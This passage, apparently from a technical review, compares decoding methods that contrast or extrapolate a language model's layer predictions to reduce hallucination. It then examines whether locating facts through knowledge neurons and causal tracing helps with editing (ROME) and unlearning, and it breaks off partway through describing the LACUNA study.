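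$$M = \begin{cases} \arg\min_{j \in \mathcal{J}} H(q_j) & \text{for open-ended questions} \\ \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} H(q_j) & \text{for factual questions} \end{cases}$$

Whether mastering a sport makes you smarter in school, for example, is an open-ended question, while which department Alan Greenspan headed is a factual one. The researchers didn't classify individual questions this way. They treated all of TruthfulQA as open-ended and every other benchmark as factual, including the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Anyone using the method on new questions would first have to decide which type they are. The maximum-entropy version is also designed to pick the flattest readout, so in a newer model it would often leave greedy decoding unchanged.

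The other part of the method extrapolates token probabilities beyond the last layer. When the prediction's rate of change shifts sharply at the last layer, the method selects the most probable tokens whose probabilities rise or fall steadily over roughly the last ten layers. It fits a straight line to each token's probabilities and extends it, usually by about five imaginary layers. Suppose Olympia's probability rises by 0.05 per layer and ends at 0.30, while Seattle's falls by 0.05 per layer and ends at 0.35. Five more layers would put Olympia at 0.55 and Seattle at 0.10.

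Das and colleagues tested the two parts separately on LLaMA-7B:

| Method | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 25.6 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| Extrapolation alone | 26.8 | 48.4 | 23.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 63.8 | 32.1 |
| DoLa with extrapolation | 34.3 | 62.8 | 33.6 |
| Entropy rule alone | 32.7 | 62.4 | 30.2 |
| Entropy rule with extrapolation | 36.1 | 63.7 | 37.0 |

By itself, the entropy rule was worse than DoLa on two of the three measures, so it isn't clearly a better way to choose a layer. The combination did better on MC1 and MC3, but for LLaMA-65B it beat DoLa by only 1.3 and 0.3 points on these measures and scored 0.4 points lower on MC2. Extrapolation also needs care, because LLaMA-7B's MC2 score fell to 54.4 when Das and colleagues applied it to all the top tokens instead of only the steadily changing ones.

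This method adds to DoLa's settings. Besides the bucket, the user has to choose the type of question, the layers used to fit the line, the threshold that triggers extrapolation and how far to extend the line.

### Fitting a line through the logits

He, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *DeLTa*, used a similar line but subtracted no premature layer. DeLTa reads the logits at every layer from a starting layer $m$ up to the final layer $N$. For each token in the vocabulary, it fits a least-squares line to those values and reads off the logit at a possibly imaginary layer $L$:

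$$\hat{z}^{(L)} = \hat{\beta}_0 + \hat{\beta}_1 L$$

A softmax over the tokens that pass DoLa's plausibility constraint then gives the probabilities. For each model and task, the user chooses $m$ from the six layers before the last and sets $L$ to $N$ or $N + 0.5$, using validation data.

DeLTa is meant to predict the output of a deeper network, but validation chose the last layer ($L = N$) in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In five of those 13, the line was fitted to only the last two layers. A line fitted to two points passes through both, so at layer $N$ it returns the final logits unchanged, and DeLTa only applies the plausibility constraint. In all five cases, its score is identical to that of a baseline that used only the constraint.

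That baseline is one of the most useful parts of the study. He and colleagues sampled their answers at random instead of decoding greedily, so removing improbable tokens could help without any change to the logits. These are accuracies in percent:

| Task and model | Ordinary sampling | Constraint only | DoLa, bottom half | DoLa, top half | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.7 | 81.6 | 76.3 | 67.9 | 81.6 |
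| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 31.0 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 38.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.8 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 81.2 |
| StrategyQA, Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 69.7 | 69.3 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 64.9 | 72.1 |

On GSM8K, the constraint accounts for 5.0 points of Llama's 7.3-point gain and for all of Qwen's gain. The ordinary runs also had no repetition penalty, while all the others used a penalty of 1.2, so the constraint-only column is a fairer baseline than the ordinary runs.

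The same column suggests that the contrast DoLa adds to the constraint lowers scores. On GSM8K and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both DoLa buckets scored below the constraint alone for all three models. DoLa appears to help Llama by about 3 points on GSM8K compared with ordinary sampling, but the contrast itself seems to have lowered Llama's score by nearly 2 points.

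DeLTa has its best results on StrategyQA, where it beat the constraint by 2.8 to 6.1 points. For Llama the line ran through layers 28 to 32, and the reading was at layer 32. Working out the least-squares formula for five points gives:

$$\hat{z}^{(32)} = 0.6\,z^{(32)} + 0.4\,z^{(31)} + 0.2\,z^{(30)} - 0.2\,z^{(28)}$$

The method gives the final layer a weight of only 0.6, gives the two layers just below it a combined weight of 0.6, and subtracts a small amount of layer 28. So it mostly smooths the last few layers. If this smoothing improved the answers, the last layer's own prediction was not the best one available.

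He and colleagues also measured how well a straight line fits the top tokens' logits across layers. Near the end of the network, lines explained around 80% to 90% of the variation, but they fitted much worse when they started from lower layers. This supports using only the last few layers. The time per token rose 1.4-fold for Qwen and about fivefold for Llama.

### Learning when to contrast

SLED (Self Logits Evolution Decoding, 2024) also uses many layers. It compares the final logits with those of earlier layers and shifts the final logits in a direction determined by the comparison. This avoids choosing a single premature layer, but the user has to set the size of the shift and the number of top tokens it affects.

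In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found SLED sensitive to its settings while developing their own method, ActLCD. Raising the nudge from 2 to 3 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.7% to 36.7%, and Mistral's from 53.5% to 36.6%. Their SLED implementation seems sound, since it reproduced the published scores for four LLaMA-2 models to within about 0.6 points.

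ActLCD leaves the contrast as it is and learns when to use it. At each token $t$, a small network outputs a switch $a_t$, which is either 1 (contrast) or 0 (ordinary decoding). In DoLa's notation, the next-token distribution becomes:

$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\big(a_t F + (1-a_t)\log q_N\big)$$

A network turns the contrast on only for tokens that need correction, because contrasting at every token can push a long answer off course. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4o mark the false parts of generated answers and treated the tokens in those parts as needing contrast. The network first learned to imitate these labels. Reinforcement learning then adjusted it, with a reward of 1 for correctly using the contrast and 2 for correctly leaving it off. The penalty was 1 for using it unnecessarily and 5 for failing to use it when needed.

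These labels mark where the model went wrong, but contrasting might not have helped there. If the early readout gives all candidate tokens about the same probability, applying the contrast at a labelled token won't change the model's first choice.

ActLCD nevertheless did better than the other methods in a comparison on five models. The scores below are the percentage of TruthfulQA answers both truthful and informative, followed by accuracy on GSM8K:

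| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | SLED | ActLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 56.0 | 40.8 / 56.2 | 27.5 / 56.7 | 44.7 / 63.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56.1 / 60.1 | 48.4 / 57.0 | 41.9 / 61.0 | 57.4 / 64.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.9 / 53.2 | 51.8 / 51.1 | 38.0 / 53.5 | 57.7 / 59.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.1 / 82.1 | 41.8 / 81.2 | 29.4 / 82.9 | 43.4 / 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 42.4 / 70.4 | 44.7 / 66.2 | 39.8 / 69.0 | 50.5 / 70.8 |

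SLED changed scores little except on GLM-4, where it lowered the TruthfulQA score by 14 points. Its lower GSM8K score with DeepSeek may be due to its settings, because a configuration in the tuning runs scored 70.4%, the same as ordinary decoding.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler switch, which used the contrast only when the model's confidence passed a threshold of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.85. With this switch, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 61.4% and 66.9% on StrategyQA, against 67.8% with ordinary decoding and 75.3% with ActLCD. So ActLCD's trained switch had learned something that confidence alone did not provide. It may partly have learned what errors look like on these benchmarks, since GPT-4o's labelling instructions cover TruthfulQA and reasoning questions much like those in the tests.

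Another test measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. Such recommendations are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. For Python, ActLCD reduced the rate in all nine models, for example from 23.0% to 16.2% in a Llama model. For JavaScript, it lowered the rate in eight models but raised GLM-4's from 9.6% to 13.1%. DoLa caused a larger increase in CodeGemma's JavaScript rate, from 12.9% to 22.4%.

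ActLCD still needs a bucket of candidate layers, and the best half of the network to take them from varied between models even on the same task. It is also the only method here that requires training, for which it needs labelled errors and hand-set rewards.

### Skipping layers and running to the end

Yu and colleagues argued that the trouble lies in stopping early, because an early readout misses the final layers that turn the vector into a clear prediction. Their method, PruneCD, gets its weaker prediction by skipping a few layers and running all the others to the end. This is possible because each layer only adds to the running vector. The score for each token that passes the plausibility constraint is:

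$$\log p_{\text{full}}(v) - \lambda \log p_{\text{pruned}}(v)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast.

To decide which layers to skip, they removed one layer at a time and measured the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA validation questions. They then skipped the $k$ layers whose removal lowered the score most. Testing every set of four layers in a 32-layer model would take 35,960 evaluations, whereas testing single layers takes at most 32. The shortcut can miss interactions between layers. For example, if two layers do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect.

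Before this search, Yu and colleagues excluded the half of the layers that matter most for predicting ordinary text. The pruned model is then more likely to stay fluent while getting facts wrong, which suits contrastive decoding better. In one example with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the skipped layers were 6, 7, 9 and 12.

The results, in percent, were:

| Llama model and method | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
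|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1-8B, ordinary | 37.3 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 77.2 |
| 3.1-8B, DoLa | 52.6 | 67.3 | 73.4 | 78.2 |
| 3.1-8B, PruneCD | 79.0 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 81.4 |
| 3.2-3B, ordinary | 37.9 | 52.3 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| 3.2-3B, DoLa | 53.4 | 52.3 | 68.5 | 66.4 |
| 3.2-3B, PruneCD | 60.0 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| 3.2-1B, ordinary | 37.6 | 33.4 | 59.2 | 35.9 |
| 3.2-1B, DoLa | 51.2 | 33.4 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
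| 3.2-1B, PruneCD | 58.1 | 34.2 | 61.7 | 39.0 |

The gain was nearly 42 points on TruthfulQA but only half a point on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall more directly. Yu and colleagues explain much of the difference by how the model declines to answer. The TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain. With PruneCD, the 8B model often wrote those words and then added a short reason, so the answer counted as informative as well as truthful. A refusal with a reason is more useful to a reader than one without, but it doesn't mean the model recalled more facts.

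The gains on GSM8K are more convincing, partly because they didn't require separate tuning for each benchmark. For the main results, Yu and colleagues did tune the settings this way, with $\lambda$ between 1.0 and 1.5 for TruthfulQA and between 0.1 and 0.3 for the other question-answering tasks. They then fixed $\lambda$ at 0.2 and skipped the same layers for four other benchmarks, including GSM8K. PruneCD still beat ordinary decoding on all four with all three models, and it raised the 8B model's GSM8K score by 4.3 points. DoLa, with its bucket also fixed, lowered the 3B model's GSM8K score by 1.4 points.

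PruneCD also raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 51.6% to 54.1%, but lowered its MC2 score on TruthfulQA from 65.1 to 60.4. It runs the full and pruned versions of the model side by side, so it is only slightly slower than ordinary decoding, at 33.7 tokens per second compared with 35.8. Running both takes extra memory, which could matter when serving many users at once.

Does it matter which layers the method skips? The closest test is a comparison with the language-agnostic layer skipping of Zhu and colleagues, which also runs to the end but skips lower layers without looking for effects on truthfulness. Yu and colleagues gave both methods a fixed strength and the same number of skipped layers:

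| Llama model | Task | Ordinary decoding | Language-agnostic skipping | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 67.0 | 67.0 | 67.1 |
| 3.1-8B | StrategyQA | 75.4 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| 3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 52.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| 3.2-3B | StrategyQA | 67.0 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| 3.2-1B | TriviaQA | 33.4 | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| 3.2-1B | StrategyQA | 59.2 | 59.8 | 61.5 |

PruneCD did slightly better throughout, so its search probably has some value. For the 8B model, though, neither method clearly improved on ordinary decoding. The comparison leaves out reasoning in languages other than English, the task for which Zhu and colleagues designed their method. Neither method uses DoLa's bucket of candidate layers, but the user must still choose how many layers to skip and how strongly to contrast.

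### Decoding from a layer near the end

All the contrastive methods assume that the last layer's prediction is better than the one they subtract. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) question this for reasoning in *Deeper is Not Always Better*. They describe a pattern like Gupta and colleagues' "guess-then-refine", but with a third stage, "perturb", in which the final layers sometimes push the result back towards generic words. They attribute this third stage to post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

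Confident Decoding searches backwards from the final layer for a nearby layer whose prediction is more confident, meaning it has lower entropy, and takes the next token from there. For example, if the entropy is 1.1 at the last layer and 0.6 at the one before, the earlier prediction may be the better one to use. The method doesn't subtract one layer's predictions from another's, and the model still runs all its layers.

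*Deeper is Not Always Better* tests its method on Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, the most recent set of models used in this line of work. A post by the researchers lists gains of up to 9.4 points on LiveCodeBench (a programming test), up to 6.5 points on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and up to 22.4% on one difficulty level of Omni-MATH (competition mathematics problems). These are the largest gains on each test, so a typical model will have gained less. The slowdown was under 2%.

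Some independent evidence supports the idea. Datta and colleagues found that the last layers widened the lead of wrong answers in letter counting, and DeLTa's smoothing on StrategyQA gave those layers less influence. But an earlier layer is not always better. Das and colleagues found that reading LLaMA-7B's answers at layer 28 of 32 lowered MC1 on TruthfulQA from 25.6 to 21.3. That model had no post-training, so the result doesn't contradict the proposed cause.

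Using confidence to find the better layer is the weaker part of the argument, because doubling every logit would lower the entropy without making the top answer more likely to be right. The researchers also present a proof that their rule loses only a limited amount compared with always picking the best layer. The proof assumes that the noise in the early readouts is bounded and that post-training is the main disturbance in the final layers, so it can't establish that real models behave this way.

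*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) records the first layer at which each token's entropy falls to a set threshold. On mathematics benchmarks, models that reason better reached this threshold at later layers. The paper's sampling method therefore treats confidence at an early layer as a possible sign of premature commitment, and confidence at a late layer as a sign of longer processing.

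The two findings can both be true. A model that reasons well might settle on an answer in a late layer, and the last layer or two might then disturb it. For a 28-layer model, the sampling method checks only every fourth layer by default, which is too coarse to detect such a disturbance. Still, a rule that searched far back for a confident layer could choose one where weaker reasoning settles, so the limit on how far back Confident Decoding searches matters.

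### Why the scores don't give a ranking

It is tempting to line up the best number from each study, but the baselines differ too much. Zhang and colleagues' ActLCD study and Yu and colleagues' PruneCD study both tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and both used Hugging Face's version of DoLa. Their scores, first for ordinary decoding and then for DoLa, were:

| Benchmark | ActLCD study | PruneCD study |
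|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 37.9 → 51.8 | 59.8 → 71.2 |
| StrategyQA | 73.5 → 71.0 | 73.7 → 71.0 |
| GSM8K | 53.2 → 51.1 | 51.6 → 50.5 |

On TruthfulQA, the same model with ordinary decoding scored 22 points higher in the PruneCD study than in the ActLCD study. Much of the gap is probably due to the judges, since the ActLCD study used GPT-4o-mini and the PruneCD study used two fine-tuned Llama 2 models. ActLCD's 57.7% is therefore lower than the PruneCD study's score for ordinary decoding, but this difference doesn't show which method is better.

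The two studies' results agree far more closely on the reasoning benchmarks, where answers are easy to mark. Both found that DoLa lowered this model's score by about 2.5 points on StrategyQA and by between 1 and 2 on GSM8K. ActLCD raised the GSM8K score by 5.8 points and PruneCD by 2.6, each over its own baseline, but the studies tuned their methods differently.

Multiple-choice scores have the same problem. Das and colleagues take their MC2 score of 63.8 for DoLa on LLaMA-7B from the original paper, while Sakai and colleagues got 56.5 when they ran it themselves. This 7.3-point gap is larger than the 6.3 points by which the best attention rule beat DoLa.

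## Tracing and editing facts: does knowing the location help?

Researchers can alter a network by switching off a neuron, replacing an internal vector or rewriting some weights. The effect on the answer is stronger evidence than a readout, but it is easy to misread, because "where is the fact?" can mean three different things:

- Storage: which weights hold the fact?
- Retrieval: at which layer, and at which word of the prompt, do those weights add the fact to the running vector?
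- Effective change: which weights could someone alter to make the model answer differently?

An edit can change a model's answer without being made where the fact is stored. For example, deleting the output head's row for "Seattle" would stop a model from naming the city where the Space Needle stands. But it would also stop the model from naming Seattle in reply to any other question, so it wouldn't show that the output head stores the Space Needle's location.

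### Knowledge neurons in BERT

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. A neuron here is one of the values computed between the two matrices of a feed-forward block. Their version of BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

Take the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. The method has four steps:

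1. Give BERT the prompt "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and record every neuron's value at the position of the blank.
2. Raise one neuron from zero to its recorded value $\bar{w}$ in 20 small steps, and add up the effect on the probability $P$ of "Dublin". This gives the neuron's attribution score.
3. Keep the neurons that score at least a fifth as high as the best one.
4. Repeat this with other wordings of the same fact, and keep only the neurons that most of the wordings share.

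In symbols, the score is:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

If only that neuron changes, the integral equals the probability of "Dublin" with the neuron at its normal value minus the probability with the neuron switched off. For Dublin, two neurons remained, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. An average of 4.13 neurons remained per fact, most of them in the topmost layers.

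Dai and colleagues then tested whether these neurons affected the model's answers. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. They also tried to change facts by rewriting the matrix rows that these neurons control. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they rewrote the rows for the same number of random neurons.

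So the neurons influence the answers, but that doesn't mean that four neurons store a fact. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold in the last step until each relation averaged between two and five neurons. Switching the neurons off still left the correct answer with about 70% of its original probability. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, so some of these neurons may respond to "capital of" and not to Dublin in particular.

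The location is also less informative than it looks, because the method examined neurons only at the blank, where BERT has to produce the answer. The method couldn't have found a neuron that retrieves the fact at the word "Ireland".

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* questions whether "knowledge" is the right word. The 2024 paper calls the original claim ambitious and compares it with earlier work that used causal analysis to study how GPT models make verbs agree with their subjects. If the same type of analysis finds influential neurons for a rule of grammar, then finding them for "Dublin" does not show that they hold a fact about the world rather than a pattern of words.

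### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied models that write from left to right, mainly the 48-layer version of GPT-2. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal vector.
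2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the subject is and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one word, and let the model continue from there.

If $P_{\text{clean}}$, $P_{\text{noise}}$ and $P_{\text{restored}}$ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, the damage and the repair are:

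$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noise}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noise}}$$

A vector with a large indirect effect carries enough information to restore the answer. Across 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

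The late layers at the last word of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The effect at the subject's name was a new finding, and it came mostly from the feed-forward blocks, whose outputs recovered up to 6.6 points at that position, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Causal tracing restores vectors rather than weights, and a vector at layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have added, so restoring it can't show which of them supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the test while holding the feed-forward blocks at their corrupted outputs. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one from higher layers worked about as well as before. This suggests that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact.

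### The ROME edit

To test whether those blocks also store facts, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a table that turns a key (a pattern for the subject) into a value (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. It runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the input to $W$ at the last token of the name. This average is the key $k$.
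2. It searches for a vector $v$ that would make the model answer "Paris" if the block returned it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else.
3. It changes $W$ just enough to return $v$ for $k$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and it helps the edit to avoid disturbing them.

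In 7,500 tests on GPT-2, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% with reworded prompts. The model still preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of similar subjects, down from 78.1% before the edit. After editing with knowledge neurons, the same model preferred the new answer in only 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit. ROME's edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at layer 18, close to the peak that causal tracing had found at layer 15.

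Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, whatever $Wk$ was before. A block that had contributed nothing about the Space Needle would return the "Paris" vector just as reliably after the edit. ROME shows that a block can hold a fact without showing that it held the old one, so the match between the two layers doesn't confirm that the middle layers store facts. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store a given fact equally well.

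### Recall in stages

Chuang and colleagues cite both lines of work in support of DoLa, although the two point to different layers. The disagreement may come partly from which positions in the text the researchers examined. Dai and colleagues examined the position of the answer, while Meng and colleagues found their new effect at the name of the subject. A fact that the model retrieves at one word and uses at another would leave traces at both.

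*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes such a process, in which feed-forward blocks in the lower layers first add many attributes to the subject's vector. For the Space Needle, these might include its city, its height and the fact that it is a tower. Attention then extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt and moves it to the end of the prompt. The attention heads may also store part of the fact, since their weights often link subjects to attributes.

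Evidence for the second step comes from experiments that block attention between two words at certain layers and check whether the model still gives the same answer. A known weakness of this test is that the information may already have passed between the words at an earlier layer. The test can still identify connections that the answer depends on.

The stages may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward blocks to recall at the subject's last token. The locations found in GPT-2 might therefore be wrong for a newer model.

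### Does tracing predict where to edit?

In Meng and colleagues' work, the tracing and editing results agreed when averaged over facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether they also agree for individual facts. If so, editing layer 5 should work better for a fact that causal tracing places at layer 5 than for one it places at layer 17.

They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. Many of these facts had their strongest tracing effect at layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range of layers 4–9 that editing methods normally change in this model. For each fact, the researchers edited nine different layers, one at a time, and compared two numbers at each layer:

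$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{noise}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back when the researchers restore the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5. The rewrite score is how much the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

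At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between trace strength and editing success was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores was explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect for each fact. The layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points once the layer was known.

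These figures overstate the contrast. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. The last layer probably accounts for most of the 94.7%. Edits there fail because ROME changes what the model retrieves at the subject's name, and there are no later attention layers to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

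But the result doesn't depend on that ceiling. When the researchers scored the edits on reworded prompts, where ROME failed more often, the layer explained 27.9% of the variation and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. The findings were similar with GPT-2, with a second set of facts, and with a tracing method that sets vectors to zero. They also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, so they can't be explained by every layer holding a bit of every fact.

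### Five versions of the editing problem

Perhaps tracing failed because inserting a false answer is the wrong test. Knowing where a fact is could be more useful for erasing or strengthening it. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some of them closer to what causal tracing does. Their example was a university in Madrid, which the model correctly places in Spain. The percentages show how much of the variation in rewrite scores the choice of layer explained, first alone and then together with the tracing effect:

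| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7 → 94.8 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 29.4 → 31.0 | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7 → 85.8 | 69.8 → 70.0 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0 → 88.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" although the subject is noisy | 42.2 → 42.5 | 63.4 → 66.6 |

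Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and has no practical use. Even there, it added at most 3.2 points for any editing method, and always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows which vectors carry information about the answer during a prediction, while editing shows where changing weights can alter the answer. To explain the difference, they suggest that one edit can override what other layers contribute, or as they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit this is a little surprising, because swapping whole layers of a transformer badly damages it.

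"Does Localization Inform Editing?" credits causal tracing with helping to show that the last token of the subject's name matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. The paper's experiments covered only short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Later tests of tracing

Two studies from 2026 suggest that part of the problem lies in tracing itself and part in how researchers average the results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts, traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three wordings. The peak was at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", at layer 16 for a wording that put the tower "in the middle of" the city, and at layer 20 for a third. Presumably the same weights store the fact however the prompt is worded. Three prompts are only an illustration, but anyone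 who edits a single layer would have to choose which wording's result to use.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in masked words over several passes. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Other ways of locating facts agreed with causal tracing in both models, so a bad tracing method doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream.

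The 0.98 figure compares layers rather than individual facts, so it does not refute Hase and colleagues. If early layers are better on average for both tracing and editing, the two curves will match even when the trace of a particular fact does not help predict where to edit it. Meng and colleagues' averages matched in the same way.

All this weakens a common argument, in which researchers locate a behaviour, edit that location, and treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right one. The edit shows that changing the location is enough to change the behaviour. Unless researchers also try other locations, they can't tell whether the one they edited was necessary or even the best choice. Wang and Veitch examined the same issue for Inference-Time Intervention, which steers a model towards truthful answers by shifting some of its internal activity.

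### Editing the lookup instead of the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer the strongest defence of localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, but they agree with critics that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They argue that it selects parts of the network by their effect on the output, and so favours parts that only extract an answer and format it. Editing those parts may block one way of retrieving the fact without removing the fact itself.

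They looked instead for the lookup stage of recall, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main test used athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer's vector, and chose the feed-forward blocks at the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those blocks so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

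When the researchers asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format, the new answer carried over better after edits to the lookup stage than after edits to any other location, by more than 40 percentage points. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup stage.

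Probe results support the explanation. After edits guided by causal tracing had changed the model's answer, a probe could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost 100% accuracy.

This is good evidence that location can affect how thorough an edit is, which Hase and colleagues didn't test by retraining. But the evidence comes mainly from one narrow task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, editing most locations worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative only for the selected athletes, because relearning was too easy when a whole sport had changed and too hard with the more varied facts from Meng and colleagues' collection. Finding the lookup stage also took manual analysis, and the probe method works only when the possible answers fall into a few categories.

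### Unlearning when the true location is known

Researchers face the same issue in unlearning, where they try to make a model forget private or dangerous information. Many methods look for the weights that hold the information and change only those, in the hope of sparing everything else. Normally nobody knows the true location, so a failure could mean either that the search went wrong or that location doesn't matter. In two studies, researchers separated these explanations by planting information in weights they chose.

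Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first tested three existing methods for finding the relevant weights. Each selected 10% of the rows in the second matrices of the feed-forward blocks. Unlearning in a random 10% of the rows balanced forgetting and retention better than using any of the three methods, in both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Lee and colleagues had adapted two of the methods to work with rows, which may have put those two methods at a disadvantage.

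The second experiment removed any doubt about the search. The researchers taught each model some invented facts about fictitious authors by updating only a randomly chosen 10% of the rows. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those same rows or a different random 10%. The scores below combine forgetting and retention over the whole course of unlearning, and higher is better:

| Unlearning method | Llama, true location | Llama, other location | OLMo, true location | OLMo, other location |
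|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The true location gave better results in four of the eight comparisons and the other location in the remaining four, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only five runs per setting, the comparisons could have missed a small advantage, but they show no sign of a large one. Changing other rows evidently works because those rows can cancel what the original rows add.

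A year later, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *LACUNA*. They inserted the personal details of invented people into OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, three to be forgotten and three to be kept, and inserted each group's details by changing only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights.

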